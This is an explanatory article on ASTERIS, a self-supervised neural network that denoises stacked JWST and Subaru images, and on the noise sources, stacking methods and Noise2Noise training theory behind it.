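# How ASTERIS separates faint astronomical signals from sky and thermal noise

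## Faint light, noise and what ASTERIS is

ASTERIS is a computer program that reduces the noise in astronomical images. It takes eight exposures of the same patch of sky, aligned so that each star or galaxy falls on the same pixels in all eight, and produces a single image with less noise than ordinary averaging would leave. It does this with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings that a computer tunes on examples. The examples are all real, noisy telescope images, never clean ones, which is why its makers call the method self-supervised. Astronomers run ASTERIS after the usual calibration of the raw data and before the software that searches the image for sources. In tests with artificial sources, it let that software detect sources about one magnitude fainter, a factor of 2.5 in brightness.

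Nearly all the images come from NIRCam, the near-infrared camera on the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), an infrared observatory with a mirror of about 25 square metres. A smaller set comes from the ground-based 8.2-metre Subaru telescope in Hawaii.

Two groups at Tsinghua University in Beijing built ASTERIS, one led by Qionghai Dai and Jiamin Wu in the Department of Automation and the other by Zheng Cai in the Department of Astronomy. Two postdoctoral researchers in automation, Yuduo Guo and Hao Zhang, share first authorship with Mingyu Li, a doctoral student in astronomy, according to Tsinghua University's *AI-Powered "ASTERIS" Model Pushes the Frontiers of Deep-Universe Exploration* (2026). The manuscript *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and includes a long technical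 supplement. The journal version (Guo and colleagues, 2026) appeared online in *Science* on 19 February 2026. The team has also released the code and trained networks.

In the paper, ASTERIS stands for Astronomical Self-supervised Transformer-based Denoising (a transformer is a type of neural network). University and press notices expand the name as Astronomical Spatiotemporal Enhancement and Reconstruction for Image Synthesis, and Chinese reports call the same program 星衍 (Xingyan). The paper's version is more informative because "image synthesis" usually means generating new pictures, while ASTERIS is trained to estimate the light that several exposures of one field have in common.

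A second notice, Tsinghua University's *Science 2026* (2026), credits the result to "computational optics and AI algorithms". Computational optics, or computational imaging, means designing the optics and the processing software together, so that the software can recover information that a conventional camera would lose. Tsinghua University's *Computational Imaging* lists the automation laboratory's earlier work of this kind, much of it in microscopy. The phrase describes the laboratory's background better than ASTERIS. Guo and colleagues did not modify either telescope. They describe no explicit optical model inside the network, though they use a computed model of JWST's optics to make the artificial sources for the tests.

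### Measuring faint light

During an exposure, light frees electrons in a detector's pixels, and the electronics then measure the accumulated charge. Brightness in the raw data is therefore a count of electrons. A filter in front of the detector admits only one band of wavelengths. F115W, the filter used in most of the tests, admits a wide band centred on 1.15 micrometres (μm), just beyond what the eye can see. Each F115W exposure in the main test field lasted 837.5 seconds, or about 14 minutes.

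Astronomers state brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale that runs backwards: the fainter the source, the larger the number. On the AB system, which Guo and colleagues use throughout,

m = 31.4 − 2.5 log₁₀(f),

where f is the flux in nanojanskys. One jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre of collecting area and per hertz of bandwidth, and a nanojansky is a billionth of that. For a source of magnitude 31 the formula gives log₁₀(f) = (31.4 − 31)/2.5 = 0.16, hence f ≈ 1.45 nanojanskys. At magnitude 32 the flux is 0.58 nanojanskys, lower by the factor of 2.5 that separates any two neighbouring magnitudes. For comparison, STScI's *NIRCam Imaging*, a guide from the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates JWST, puts a source of magnitude 29 at about 9 nanojanskys. NIRCam can detect such a source securely in 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours.

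A telescope spreads a point of light into a small blur, called the point spread function (PSF), because of the wave nature of light and the shape of the mirror. In the F115W images, the bright core of this blur is about 0.036 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and a circle of radius 0.136 arcseconds encloses 80 per cent of the light. The pixels of the processed images are 0.04 arcseconds across. At Subaru, turbulence in the air widens the core to about 0.7 arcseconds. A wider blur makes images less sharp and measurements noisier. Astronomers measure a source by adding up the pixels inside a small circle, the aperture, and a wider blur needs a larger aperture, which takes in more of the surrounding sky.

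Noise is whatever makes the measured value scatter around the true one. Its standard deviation is σ, and the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is the measured brightness divided by its uncertainty. A common way to find that uncertainty is to place many apertures on empty sky and measure how much the brightness in them varies. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 apertures in their galaxy search.

A detection limit is the magnitude at which a source reaches a chosen S/N, often 5. The threshold is this strict because images contain so many pixels. If noise followed the bell curve exactly, chance alone would push about one pixel in 740 above 3σ and one in 3.5 million above 5σ. An image of 1,650 by 1,650 pixels, which ASTERIS can process in one run, would then contain about 3,700 false peaks at 3σ and about one at 5σ. Published limits are hard to compare without their definitions, because conventions differ.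 The depth curves in STScI's *NIRCam Imaging Sensitivity* are calculated for an S/N of 10 and an aperture radius of 0.08 arcseconds at short wavelengths, whereas Guo and colleagues quote 5σ limits and use a radius of 0.14 arcseconds in their tests with artificial sources. Changing from 10σ to 5σ alone makes the same image look 0.75 magnitudes deeper.

### Where the noise comes from

Light arrives as individual photons, at random times. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √N. This variation is called photon noise, shot noise or Poisson noise, and it affects all light that reaches the detector, including light the astronomer does not want.

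*How Dark the Sky* (Rigby, Lightsey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a source of magnitude 29.1. In the deepest near-infrared image from the Hubble Space Telescope, a 323,000-second exposure, such a source yields roughly 9,000 electrons and the background beneath it yields a million. Astronomers can easily subtract the average background, which they measure from the empty sky nearby, but its random scatter remains. That scatter is √1,000,000 = 1,000 electrons, so the S/N cannot exceed 9 however accurately the average is known. The paper cites a pre-launch expectation that JWST would reach the same S/N in only 9,500 seconds, from 1,600 source electrons and 20,000 background electrons.

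Scaled to magnitude 31, these figures mean the source would supply about 280 electrons in 9,500 seconds, or 25 in one exposure of 837.5 seconds. The background would supply about 1,760 electrons in that exposure, with a random scatter of 42, which is larger than the source's 25-electron signal.

Most of this background comes from dust between the planets, which reflects sunlight at short wavelengths and emits thermal radiation at long ones. Astronomers call the sum zodiacal light. It is weakest near 3 μm, where the reflected sunlight has faded and the thermal emission is still weak. Its brightness depends on how far the telescope points from the plane of the planets' orbits, and it changes with the date as JWST looks through different depths of dust. Two exposures of the same galaxies taken in different months can therefore have different backgrounds.

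Dust in the Milky Way adds a fainter foreground. It does not vary with time, but its structure across the image makes it harder to subtract than a uniform glow. *JWST's PEARLS* (2022), an early survey paper, also includes diffuse light from beyond the Galaxy in its sum of sky brightness. Catalogued objects do not account for this light, but some of it may come from galaxies too faint for the survey to detect. If so, a deeper image would show part of the background as individual sources.

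JWST also has no tube around its mirrors, so light from outside the field of view can scatter into the camera. Rigby and colleagues found that this stray light was about 20 per cent weaker than predicted. In the near infrared it contributes less than the light from within the field, but they calculate that without it, exposures could be 30 to 40 per cent shorter for the same depth.

A ground-based telescope also collects unwanted light from the atmosphere. Molecules high in the air, mainly hydroxyl, emit near-infrared light called airglow, whose brightness can change within minutes. The air also scatters light from other directions into the telescope. Both raise the background, which increases the photon noise.

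The detector contributes noise even in complete darkness. Each measurement of a pixel's charge has a random error, called read noise. NIRCam measures the charge repeatedly during an exposure and fits a line through the values. STScI's *NIRCam Detector Readout* notes that the fit lowers the read noise and also reveals cosmic rays, fast particles that make the charge jump. STScI's *NIRCam Detector Performance* puts the remaining noise, including noise from the small current that leaks through an unlit pixel, at 7.8 electrons per pixel in 1,000 seconds for the short-wavelength detectors and 9.3 for the long-wavelength ones.

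Independent noises add as squares, so detector noise can be compared with sky noise by squaring each. An aperture with a radius of 2.5 pixels covers about 20 pixels. Over 9,500 seconds, in integrations of 1,000 seconds each, the squared detector noise in those pixels is roughly 11,000, compared with 20,000 from the background and 1,600 from the source itself. Photon noise alone would allow an S/N of 11 for the source of magnitude 29.1. Including detector noise lowers this to 9, the value that Rigby and colleagues cite, though the agreement may be partly luck, since their aperture could differ from this one. The estimate is also consistent with *NIRCam Performance on JWST In Flight* (2022), which describes the camera as background-limited through its wide filters, meaning that the background is the largest source of noise. But it suggests that the detector's share is still substantial, and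 that share should be larger through narrower filters, which admit less light from the sky.

Some of the detector noise has a pattern. The readout electronics drift slowly as they read the pixels, at 10 microseconds per pixel, so pixels read shortly after one another share much of the same error. Engineers call this 1/f noise because it is stronger at low frequencies. *JWST Noise Floor I* (2020) shows that this noise is correlated along the direction in which the electronics read each row, and in images it appears as faint horizontal stripes. *The JWST Early Release Observations* (2022) reports that the stripes hardly mattered for bright nebulae but were conspicuous in the first deep image of a galaxy cluster. The correction masked the bright sources and adjusted each row using its median, though the paper notes that finer variations might survive. Guo and colleagues also subtract the stripes,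 separately for each of the detector's amplifiers, before ASTERIS receives the data.

A network can learn to predict noise only if the noise has a pattern. The photon noise in one pixel carries no information about the photon noise in the next, so training can't help predict it. A leftover stripe or a patch of scattered light extends over many pixels, so some of them can be used to estimate the error in others. Guo and colleagues start from the premise that part of the noise is correlated in this way, between neighbouring pixels and between exposures, and that a network could in principle learn it. But by the estimate above, photon noise from the sky is the larger share, so a network that only cleaned up residual stripes would probably gain little. A large gain must also draw on regularities in the signal. A real source is at least as wide as the PSF and appears at the same place in all eight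 exposures.

### How much of the noise is heat

Press accounts emphasize the telescope's heat. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop AI model to push deep-space exploration* names "background sky noise and thermal radiation from telescopes" as the obstacles. The astronomy department's notice and Deng (2026), in the *Guangming Daily* report *最暗弱深空星系图绘制成功*, both describe the telescope's own heat as part of a "fog" over the images. In the paper itself, Guo and colleagues give zodiacal emission, Galactic foregrounds and atmospheric scattering as examples of background that better hardware cannot remove, but their examples do not include telescope heat.

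The paper's list is the better guide for the JWST images. A warm telescope glows in the infrared, but JWST's sunshield lets its mirrors cool to between 35 and 55 kelvin, more than 200 degrees below the freezing point of water. Rigby and colleagues measured the total background during the telescope's first months and subtracted the expected light from the sky. They conclude that zodiacal light limits observations at wavelengths shorter than 12.5 μm, and that the observatory's own heat limits them at longer wavelengths. At 10 μm, they estimate that this heat contributes 1 to 6 megajanskys per steradian (a unit of brightness per area of sky), compared with about 15 expected from zodiacal light. At 20 μm, the heat contributes 155 and zodiacal light about 31.

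NIRCam detects light up to 5 μm, and the longest-wavelength filter in the ASTERIS data is centred on 4.8 μm. Planck's law, which relates an object's temperature to its glow, predicts that a surface at 55 kelvin has a brightness of less than a trillionth of a megajansky per steradian at that wavelength. Warmer parts of the spacecraft could scatter heat into the camera, but Rigby and colleagues found that the measured brightness between 3 and 5 μm closely follows the expected zodiacal light. Thermal noise from the telescope is therefore almost irrelevant to these images. It would matter for JWST's mid-infrared instrument, MIRI, but the published work does not apply ASTERIS to MIRI images. Xinhua's statement that the method "extends observational coverage" from 500 nanometres to 5 μm also needs correcting, because the JWST filters in the study lie within the range that NIRCam already covered.

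Heat also enters the NIRCam images by other routes. Beyond about 3 μm, the zodiacal light is thermal radiation from dust that sunlight has warmed. According to STScI's *JWST Background Model*, this glow rises so steeply from 4 to 8 μm that, near the long-wavelength end of NIRCam's range, the medium-width filters are more sensitive than the wide one. In electrical engineering, "thermal noise" instead means the random motion of charge in a circuit at any temperature above absolute zero. This motion causes part of NIRCam's read noise. It also leaves a random offset of about 35 electrons each time the electronics reset a pixel, which the repeated measurements remove almost completely. The press accounts refer to radiation from telescopes, so they are clearly not describing zodiacal light or circuit noise.

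"Thermal noise" is a fair description of part of the noise in the Subaru images. Guo and colleagues took these ground-based test images through the Ks filter, centred on 2.15 μm, with a telescope and an atmosphere not far from the freezing point of water. By Planck's law, a perfect emitter at 0 °C has a brightness of about 90 megajanskys per steradian at that wavelength. Even if the mirrors and the air together emit only a tenth as well, their emission is at least 30 times the entire background that JWST sees in a dark field at 2 μm. The "s" in Ks stands for "short", because the filter cuts off early to exclude the longer wavelengths, where this heat would swamp everything else. Within the band, heat adds to the airglow and becomes more important towards the long end. However, Guo and colleagues point to atmospheric scattering and turbulence to explain why a network trained on JWST images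 makes mistakes on Subaru images.

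## Stacking exposures and its limits

Astronomers reduce random noise from the sky, the telescope and the detector by averaging many exposures of the same field, a method called co-addition or stacking. Guo and colleagues use stacking as their main baseline for ASTERIS, so the size of any gain depends partly on how well the stacking works.

### From separate exposures to one image

JWST shifts its pointing slightly between the exposures that will be stacked, a technique called dithering. A source then falls on different pixels in each exposure, so a dead pixel spoils only one measurement of it. According to STScI's *JWST Dithering Overview*, dithering also reduces the effect of errors in the flat field, the map that corrects for differences in sensitivity between pixels. Larger shifts fill the roughly 5-arcsecond gaps between NIRCam's short-wavelength detectors.

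A short-wavelength NIRCam pixel covers 0.031 arcseconds, almost the full width of the PSF's core in F115W. In *Drizzle*, Fruchter and Hook call a detector well sampled only if about 2.5 pixels or more fit across the core. Exposures shifted by a fraction of a pixel sample the same blur at different points, so together they recover some of the detail that a single exposure misses.

Software then combines the exposures, following the steps in STScI's *calwebb_image3*. It corrects small pointing errors by matching sources across exposures. It also brings the backgrounds, which change with time, to a common level.

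The next step removes outliers, mostly cosmic rays that survived the earlier processing. In the procedure that STScI's *Imaging Data* describes, the software temporarily puts all exposures on one grid and takes the median at each position, which a single wild value hardly moves. It maps this median image back onto each original exposure and flags a pixel if

|d − b| > c·g + k·σ,

where d is the pixel's value, b is the value from the median image and σ is the pixel's expected noise. The quantity g is the largest difference between b and its four neighbours, and c and k are adjustable settings. The term with g raises the tolerance on the flanks of stars, where a tiny misalignment produces a large difference. The rule assumes that the sky does not change, so it can erase an asteroid that moves between exposures.

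The software must estimate σ independently of the values it is testing. If it computed σ from the same eight values, a single cosmic ray would inflate σ too. However bright the cosmic ray was, it could never lie more than 2.65σ from their mean, so a 3σ threshold would reject nothing. Guo and colleagues use a 3σ threshold for their comparison stacks, but they had already run the pipeline's own rejection, so how σ was estimated should matter little if the pipeline caught the cosmic rays.

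The exposures still have different pixel grids, so the JWST pipeline resamples them onto a common one using Drizzle, a method Fruchter and Hook developed for the Hubble Deep Field. Drizzle can shrink each input pixel to a smaller square, called a "drop". It lays the drop on the output grid and divides its value among the output pixels in proportion to the overlap. Each output pixel is a weighted average of the drops that overlap it. ASTERIS receives the eight resampled images separately, just before the final averaging across exposures.

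### The square-root law

Let the value at one position in exposure i be xᵢ = s + nᵢ, where s is the true brightness and nᵢ is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of M exposures is s plus the average of the noises. The variance of the summed noise contains M terms of size σ², plus a cross term for every pair of exposures. If the noises are independent, the cross terms average to zero because each noise has mean zero. The variance of the average is then Mσ²/M² = σ²/M, so the noise falls by a factor of √M and the S/N rises by the same factor. Averaging eight exposures improves the S/N by a factor of 2.8, or 1.1 magnitudes.

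Guo and colleagues state that this law requires noise to be independent and identically distributed from pixel to pixel. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the derivation treats one position at a time. Noise can be correlated between neighbouring pixels, as long as it is not correlated between exposures.

Errors that repeat from one exposure to the next do break the law. If any two exposures have a correlation ρ between their noises, the variance of the average is

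σ² [1/M + ρ(1 − 1/M)],

which can never fall below ρσ². Even a correlation of 1 per cent is costly in a deep stack. Going from 8 to 168 exposures, the numbers available in the main test field, should gain 1.65 magnitudes with independent noise. With ρ = 0.01 it gains less than 1.2.

*MIRI Deep Imaging Survey (MIDIS) of the Hubble Ultra Deep Field* (2024) measured how the noise in blank patches of sky changed with exposure time t in data from JWST's mid-infrared camera. With a customized background subtraction, the noise fell as 1/√t. With the standard pipeline, it fell much more slowly, presumably because many exposures shared part of the background error. Dithering also helps, because an error fixed to the detector lands on a different piece of sky in each exposure, so at any one position it behaves more like independent noise. But the shift must be larger than the defect, and a patch of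 scattered light can be wider than the shift.

### What a magnitude costs

Detecting a source one magnitude fainter at the same S/N against the same background requires reducing the noise by a factor of 2.512. By the square-root law, this takes 2.512² = 6.3 times the exposure time. Guo and colleagues write that moving JWST's 5σ limit in F115W from magnitude 31 to 32 would lengthen the observation from 4 days to about a month. The factor of 6.3 gives 25 days.

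The required exposure time rises this steeply only for sources fainter than the background beneath them. When a source's own photon noise dominates, reaching one magnitude fainter takes only 2.5 times the exposure.

A wider mirror is the other way to detect fainter sources. The light it collects from a source grows as D², where D is its diameter. If diffraction alone sets the blur, as it nearly does in space, the area of sky beneath the source shrinks as 1/D², so the total background collected with the source stays constant. The S/N therefore grows as D², and reaching one magnitude fainter requires a mirror √2.512 ≈ 1.6 times wider. JWST's collecting area would have to grow from 25 to about 63 square metres. Under a turbulent atmosphere, the blur does not shrink as the mirror widens, so the S/N grows only as D and the mirror must be 2.5 times wider.

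| Gain in depth (magnitudes) | Exposure time | Mirror width, limited by diffraction | Mirror width, limited by the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.6 |
| 1.0 | × 6.3 | × 1.6 | × 2.5 |
| 1.65 | × 21 | × 2.1 | × 4.6 |
| 2.0 | × 40 | × 2.5 | × 6.3 |

These factors also determine how much telescope time better software could save. A method that gained a full magnitude from eight exposures would reach the depth of a plain stack of about 50. In the main test field, that would save roughly ten hours, but only for the kind of source on which the gain holds.

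### Why neighbouring pixels share noise

Photon noise and read noise are nearly independent from pixel to pixel when the detector records them. Much of the noise correlation in a finished image comes from resampling, which divides one input pixel among several output pixels and so gives each of them a share of the same random error.

Fruchter and Hook worked out how badly this misleads anyone who measures noise from the scatter of single pixels. They define a ratio R, the true noise over a large area divided by the noise that the pixel scatter would predict. Let p be the width of the drop and s the width of an output pixel, both in units of the input pixel, and let r = p/s. For many evenly spread dithers,

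R = r / (1 − 1/(3r)) if r ≥ 1, and R = 1 / (1 − r/3) if r ≤ 1.

Their typical settings, p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, give R = 1.66. STScI's *Step Arguments* lists p = 1 as the JWST default. With that value and ASTERIS's grid of 0.04 arcseconds, R is about 1.35 for the short-wavelength detectors and about 2.0 for the long-wavelength ones, whose pixels are 0.063 arcseconds wide. Ignoring the correlation would overstate the depth in a large aperture by 0.3 magnitudes in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

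Noise is also correlated between pixels in real NIRCam images. If pixels were independent, the noise in a circular aperture would grow in proportion to its diameter. *JWST/NIRCam Narrowband Survey of Paβ Emitters in the Spiderweb Protocluster at z=2.16* (2024) placed some 30,000 apertures of each size on blank sky and found that in F115W the noise grew as the diameter to the power 1.5, so doubling the diameter multiplied the noise by 2.8 instead of 2. *JEMS* (2023), a survey whose images Guo and colleagues use for training, was slightly shallower than JWST's exposure calculator predicts, because the calculator leaves out this correlation. Mapping all the correlations is possible in principle, but *WFPC2 Observations of the Hubble Deep Field-South* reports that it would take a very large amount of computation. The scatter between empty apertures is easier to measure and includes the correlated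 noise whatever its cause.

Correlated noise also looks different from independent noise. *Probing sub-galactic mass structure with the power spectrum of surface-brightness anomalies* (2023) compared resampled blank sky from Hubble with simulated independent noise with the same total variance. The resampled sky was blotchy, with more variance on large scales and less on scales below 0.1 arcseconds. Blotches a few pixels wide make faint galaxies harder to identify because the galaxies are about that size.

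Other correlations, including 1/f stripes, are already present before resampling. STScI's *1/f noise* explains that in exposures with many readings, the line fit averages over the fluctuations that cause the stripes, so they look more like ordinary random noise. STScI's *NIRCam 1/f Noise Removal Methods* says that stripes can hide a faint source or make a detection seem more significant than it is. Scattered light and uneven foregrounds add smooth structure over hundreds of pixels.

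The PSF, which Guo and colleagues also name as a cause of correlated noise, correlates the signal rather than the photon noise. The telescope blurs the light, so a star that brightens one pixel also brightens its neighbours in known proportions. Each photon still lands in one pixel at random, so the photon noise remains independent between pixels. Galaxies too faint to detect individually are blurred too, and their light forms a faint texture that is identical in every exposure and does not average away.

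A plain average uses none of these correlations, because the result at each position depends only on the M values recorded there. Some of the correlations would not be worth exploiting. Resampling introduces correlations but adds no new information, so a program that learned to undo it would at best recover what was lost through careless handling.

### Smoothing and the matched filter

The simplest way to use neighbouring pixels is to average them. Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a mean of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve. Guo and colleagues use a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel for comparison, which reduces the scatter between pixels by a factor of 3.5 when the noise is independent. Smoothing also flattens sources. If the PSF's core were Gaussian, this smoothing would widen it from 0.036 to about 0.1 arcseconds, and two close galaxies could merge into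 one. A narrower histogram of pixel values is weak evidence of a deeper image, because smoothing always narrows the histogram, whether or not it makes any source easier to detect.

How wide should the smoothing be? For an isolated point source the question has an exact answer. Suppose the source has total flux T, the PSF puts a fraction Pₖ of its light into pixel k, and every pixel has independent noise σ. A weighted sum of the pixels with weights wₖ has

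S/N = T Σ wₖPₖ / (σ √Σ wₖ²).

The S/N of the weighted sum is largest when each pixel's weight is proportional to Pₖ, the share of the source's light that pixel should contain. The S/N is then (T/σ) √Σ Pₖ². Repeating the weighted sum at every position in the image gives the matched filter, which is equivalent to smoothing the image with the telescope's PSF.

Zackay and Ofek (2015), in *How to coadd images?*, derive the same filter from a stronger principle. If the noise is Gaussian, the filter's output is equivalent to the likelihood ratio between "a source is here" and "no source is here". By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test detects more sources at the same false-alarm rate. This limit applies to any method, including a neural network, if the source is an isolated point, the PSF is known, and the Gaussian noise is white, meaning independent between pixels and equally strong in all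 of them.

Each assumption can fail. Galaxies vary in shape, and a filter of the wrong width loses sensitivity. For Gaussian profiles, a filter k times too wide or too narrow achieves 2k/(k² + 1) of the best S/N, so an error of a factor of two lowers the S/N by 20 per cent, or about a quarter of a magnitude. JWST's PSF has broad wings that contain much of the light. It encloses 80 per cent of the light within 0.136 arcseconds, while a Gaussian with the same core would do so within 0.027. In a crowded field, light from one source contaminates the filter's output for the next.

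If the noise is correlated but astronomers know its pattern, a modified filter with weights C⁻¹P is still optimal, where P is the list of PSF fractions and C is the matrix of noise covariances between pixels. In a striped image, these weights become negative along the row on either side of the source, which subtracts the stripe. But C is hard to determine because it varies across the image and between exposures. A network that learns from examples could have an advantage when C is not well known.

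The filtered image suits detection and brightness measurements but little else, because filtering blurs it a second time and leaves its pixels strongly correlated. Astronomers therefore usually find sources on a filtered copy and measure their shapes on the original. Source Extractor, the detection program that Guo and colleagues use, can apply such a filter, so even a plain stack may get part of the benefit before any comparison.

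### Optimal co-addition

Zackay and Ofek show that when exposures differ in quality, the most sensitive stack for detecting faint point sources comes from filtering each exposure with its own PSF, weighting it by its transparency divided by its noise variance, and then adding the results. The usual order, adding before filtering, mixes different blurs that no single filter fits. With correct weights, even a poor exposure adds a little sensitivity and is worth keeping. This applies to blurred or noisy exposures, but not to those with artefacts outside the noise model, such as the 27 that Guo and colleagues excluded from their galaxy search because of scattered light and wave-like patterns.

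Zackay and Ofek tested the method on 100 simulated sets of 20 images, in which the width of the blur varied from 1.5 to 6 pixels. It gave an S/N about 5 per cent (0.05 magnitudes) higher than one common weighting scheme and 10 per cent (0.1 magnitudes) higher than another. The gains should be smaller for JWST, whose PSF is much steadier. They could matter more at Subaru, where the air changes the blur from one exposure to the next.

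Simply adding exposures leaves cosmic rays in the result. Taking the median suppresses them, but for many exposures with Gaussian noise, the median is about 25 per cent noisier than the mean. If the exposures have different PSFs, the median also distorts sources by an amount that depends on their brightness. Zackay and Ofek prefer to find outliers before stacking by subtracting images from each other.

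If all exposures have the same PSF, transparency and noise properties, applying the filter before or after adding them gives the same result. If their noise is also Gaussian and independent between exposures, the average retains all their information about an unchanging scene, so a program gains nothing from reading eight separate images instead. ASTERIS can benefit from reading them separately only where they don't meet these conditions: a cosmic-ray trace in one of them, stripes that are stronger in some than in others, a shift by a fraction of a pixel, or scattered light that stays fixed on the detector while the sky moves.

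A plain average followed by a well-chosen matched filter is therefore a strong baseline for isolated point sources, which Guo and colleagues inject in their main test. They compare ASTERIS with Gaussian smoothing, two neural denoisers and two patch-matching filters, but not with a filter made from JWST's PSF or with optimal co-addition.

### Matching patches across the image

The two patch-matching filters use pixels from farther away. BM3D (Block-Matching and 3D Filtering) takes a small patch of the image, finds similar ones and stacks them into a three-dimensional block. A transform then rewrites the block as a weighted sum of simple patterns. Structure that the patches share is concentrated in a few large coefficients, while white noise spreads evenly over all of them. The program sets the small coefficients to zero, reverses the transform and puts the cleaned patches back. A second pass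 uses the cleaned image as a guide and shrinks the coefficients by varying amounts instead of cutting them off.

BM4D applies the same idea to volumes, grouping small cubes instead of flat patches. For a set of exposures, the third dimension of the cube is the exposure number. Guo and colleagues ran BM3D on the finished stack. They ran BM4D on the eight separate exposures and averaged the results. They set the assumed noise to 0.05 for the stack and 0.13 for the exposures. The ratio of 2.6 is close to the √8 ≈ 2.8 that independent noise would give.

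Both filters assume that the scene repeats itself and that the noise is white, with a known strength. Everyday photographs often meet the first condition because their edges and textures recur, but most patches in a deep astronomical image are nearly empty. A source well below the noise in each of its pixels has little influence on which patches look alike, and its coefficients can be small enough for the program to delete. Correlated noise causes the opposite error. A blotch from resampling produces larger coefficients than white noise of the assumed strength would, so it can survive the threshold and look like a faint galaxy.

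## Learning to remove noise without a clean image

BM3D and BM4D rely on fixed assumptions about what signal and noise look like, but a neural network can learn this from examples. In supervised training, each example pairs a noisy image (the input) with a clean image of the same scene (the target). Training adjusts the network's settings to minimize the loss, which measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the targets.

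### Why clean targets are scarce

No clean image of the sky exists, because every exposure contains photon noise. Training a denoiser to match a clean image therefore requires a substitute. The usual substitutes are simulated images and long exposures, but Guo and colleagues see problems with both.

A simulation supplies the exact answer for every pixel, but the network then learns the simulated noise and galaxies. In *AstroSURE*, Vaheb, Fabbro and Draper (2026) trained two versions of a network on simulated images with clean targets and tested both on images with a detailed model of sky and detector noise. The version trained on the detailed noise reached a mean squared error of 2.6, in the units of their images. The version trained on a simpler mixture of photon and read noise reached 118, compared with 189 for the untreated images. It still detected 79.4 per cent of the objects, against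 81.0 per cent for the other version, so the wrong noise model harmed the brightness values far more than detection.

A further mismatch arises when real images differ from the simulated ones used for training. Vaheb and colleagues also adapted a network trained on simulated space telescope images to real images without clean targets. On Hubble images, the detection rate rose from 31.1 to 35.7 per cent. On images from the ground-based Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope, it rose only from 20.3 to 20.8 per cent. They attribute this smaller gain to the blurring and brighter sky that the simulations lacked.

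Long exposures contain real noise and real galaxies, but they require a lot of telescope time. In the main ASTERIS test field, the 168 exposures through the F115W filter took 39 hours. By the square-root law, averaging all 168 leaves 4.6 times less noise than averaging eight, but some noise remains. Few fields have data this deep, and training a network on a handful of them would cover little of the sky's variety.

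### The Noise2Noise argument

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, showed that the target can be as noisy as the input. Let s be the true brightness of a pixel, x the noisy input, f(x) the network's output for that pixel, and y = s + n the noisy target. The expected squared error against the noisy target is

E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − s)²] − 2E[(f(x) − s)n] + E[n²].

The first term on the right is the error against the clean image, which nobody can compute. The last term is the variance of the target's noise, which doesn't depend on the network. The middle term is zero if n averages to zero for every combination of input x and true brightness s, because f(x) − s depends only on x and s. The error against the noisy target then differs from the error against the clean image by a constant, so the same network settings minimize both.

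During training, the loss never comes close to zero, because the network cannot predict the noise in the target. It can learn the estimate with the lowest expected squared error, f(x) = E[s | x]. This is the average of all the true brightnesses that could have produced the input, each weighted by its probability. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) points out that training on clean targets leads to the same kind of average. In principle, noisy targets therefore work as well as clean ones, though neither method recovers the true image.

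Lehtinen and colleagues tested the argument on photographs with artificial Gaussian noise. They scored the results in decibels, a scale on which a 10 dB increase means a tenfold lower squared error. Training on clean targets gave 31.63 dB and training on noisy ones gave 31.61 dB, a difference of half a per cent in squared error. BM3D scored 30.89 dB.

The equivalence is exact only with unlimited data. With N target values that have independent noise, the noise shifts the solution by a random amount whose variance is the average noise variance divided by N. The shift was noticeable when Lehtinen and colleagues trained a network on 860 computer-rendered scenes, each with one fixed noisy target. The network scored 0.5 dB lower than one trained equally long on clean targets, and it needed about twice the training to match that score.

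But noisy targets also require fewer exposures, so a fair comparison keeps the total number of exposures the same. Lehtinen and colleagues did this in another test, with a total of 2,000. In the traditional approach, they used 20 exposures of each of 100 scenes, with one as the input and the average of the other 19 as a nearly clean target. Using the same exposures in every possible pairing improved the result by several tenths of a decibel. Using two exposures of each of 1,000 scenes instead improved it by several tenths more. Data from many fields of moderate depth may therefore be more useful for training than data from a few very deep ones. ASTERIS also re-pairs exposures, drawing a new random set of inputs before each pass through the training data.

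Like the square-root law, the derivation still holds when noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, as it is in resampled JWST images. When Lehtinen and colleagues blurred the noise to correlate it, training slowed, but the final quality stayed within 0.1 dB.

### What happens when a condition fails

A network trained with squared error to predict a target y = s + n (signal plus noise) from an input x generally learns E[y | x] = E[s | x] + E[n | x]. Its output therefore includes any part of the target's noise that the input helps to predict.

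The network can learn to preserve errors that the input and target share. On blank sky, if the two have Gaussian noise of equal strength with correlation ρ, the best prediction of the target is ρ times the input, so the network learns to keep that fraction of the noise. It also learns to keep some noise if an exposure contributes to both the input and the target. For example, a network trained to predict the 168-exposure average from the average of eight of those exposures would learn to preserve 8/168, or about 5 per cent, of the input's noise.

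ASTERIS avoids this overlap by using different exposures for input and target. This does not help with scattered light or an uneven foreground that lies at the same place on the sky in every exposure. The loss does not distinguish such structure from a galaxy, so the network learns to preserve it. Dithering does not remove it either, because dithering helps only with errors fixed to the detector.

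Guo and colleagues demonstrated a related failure in a trained network. It produced many false sources when they gave it eight copies of one exposure, and still produced many when they gave it two copies each of four exposures. During training, a bump that appeared in several exposures was usually real, but copying an exposure repeats its noise as well.

The noise must also average to zero. If the targets have a leftover background, the network adds it to its output. Clipping the targets also breaks this condition, as Lehtinen and colleagues note for overexposed photographs. ASTERIS sets aside values above 3σ before training, so it is somewhat exposed to this problem. If every value above 3σ became exactly 3σ, the average for a pixel with a true brightness of 2σ would fall to 1.92σ. For an empty pixel, the average would change by less than a thousandth of σ.

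Nonlinear rescaling of the target images can distort the result, because the average of the rescaled values is not the rescaled average. Lehtinen and colleagues found that compressing the brightness range of the targets made the denoised images visibly too dark. ASTERIS avoids this problem by rescaling linearly, subtracting one constant from the values and dividing the result by another.

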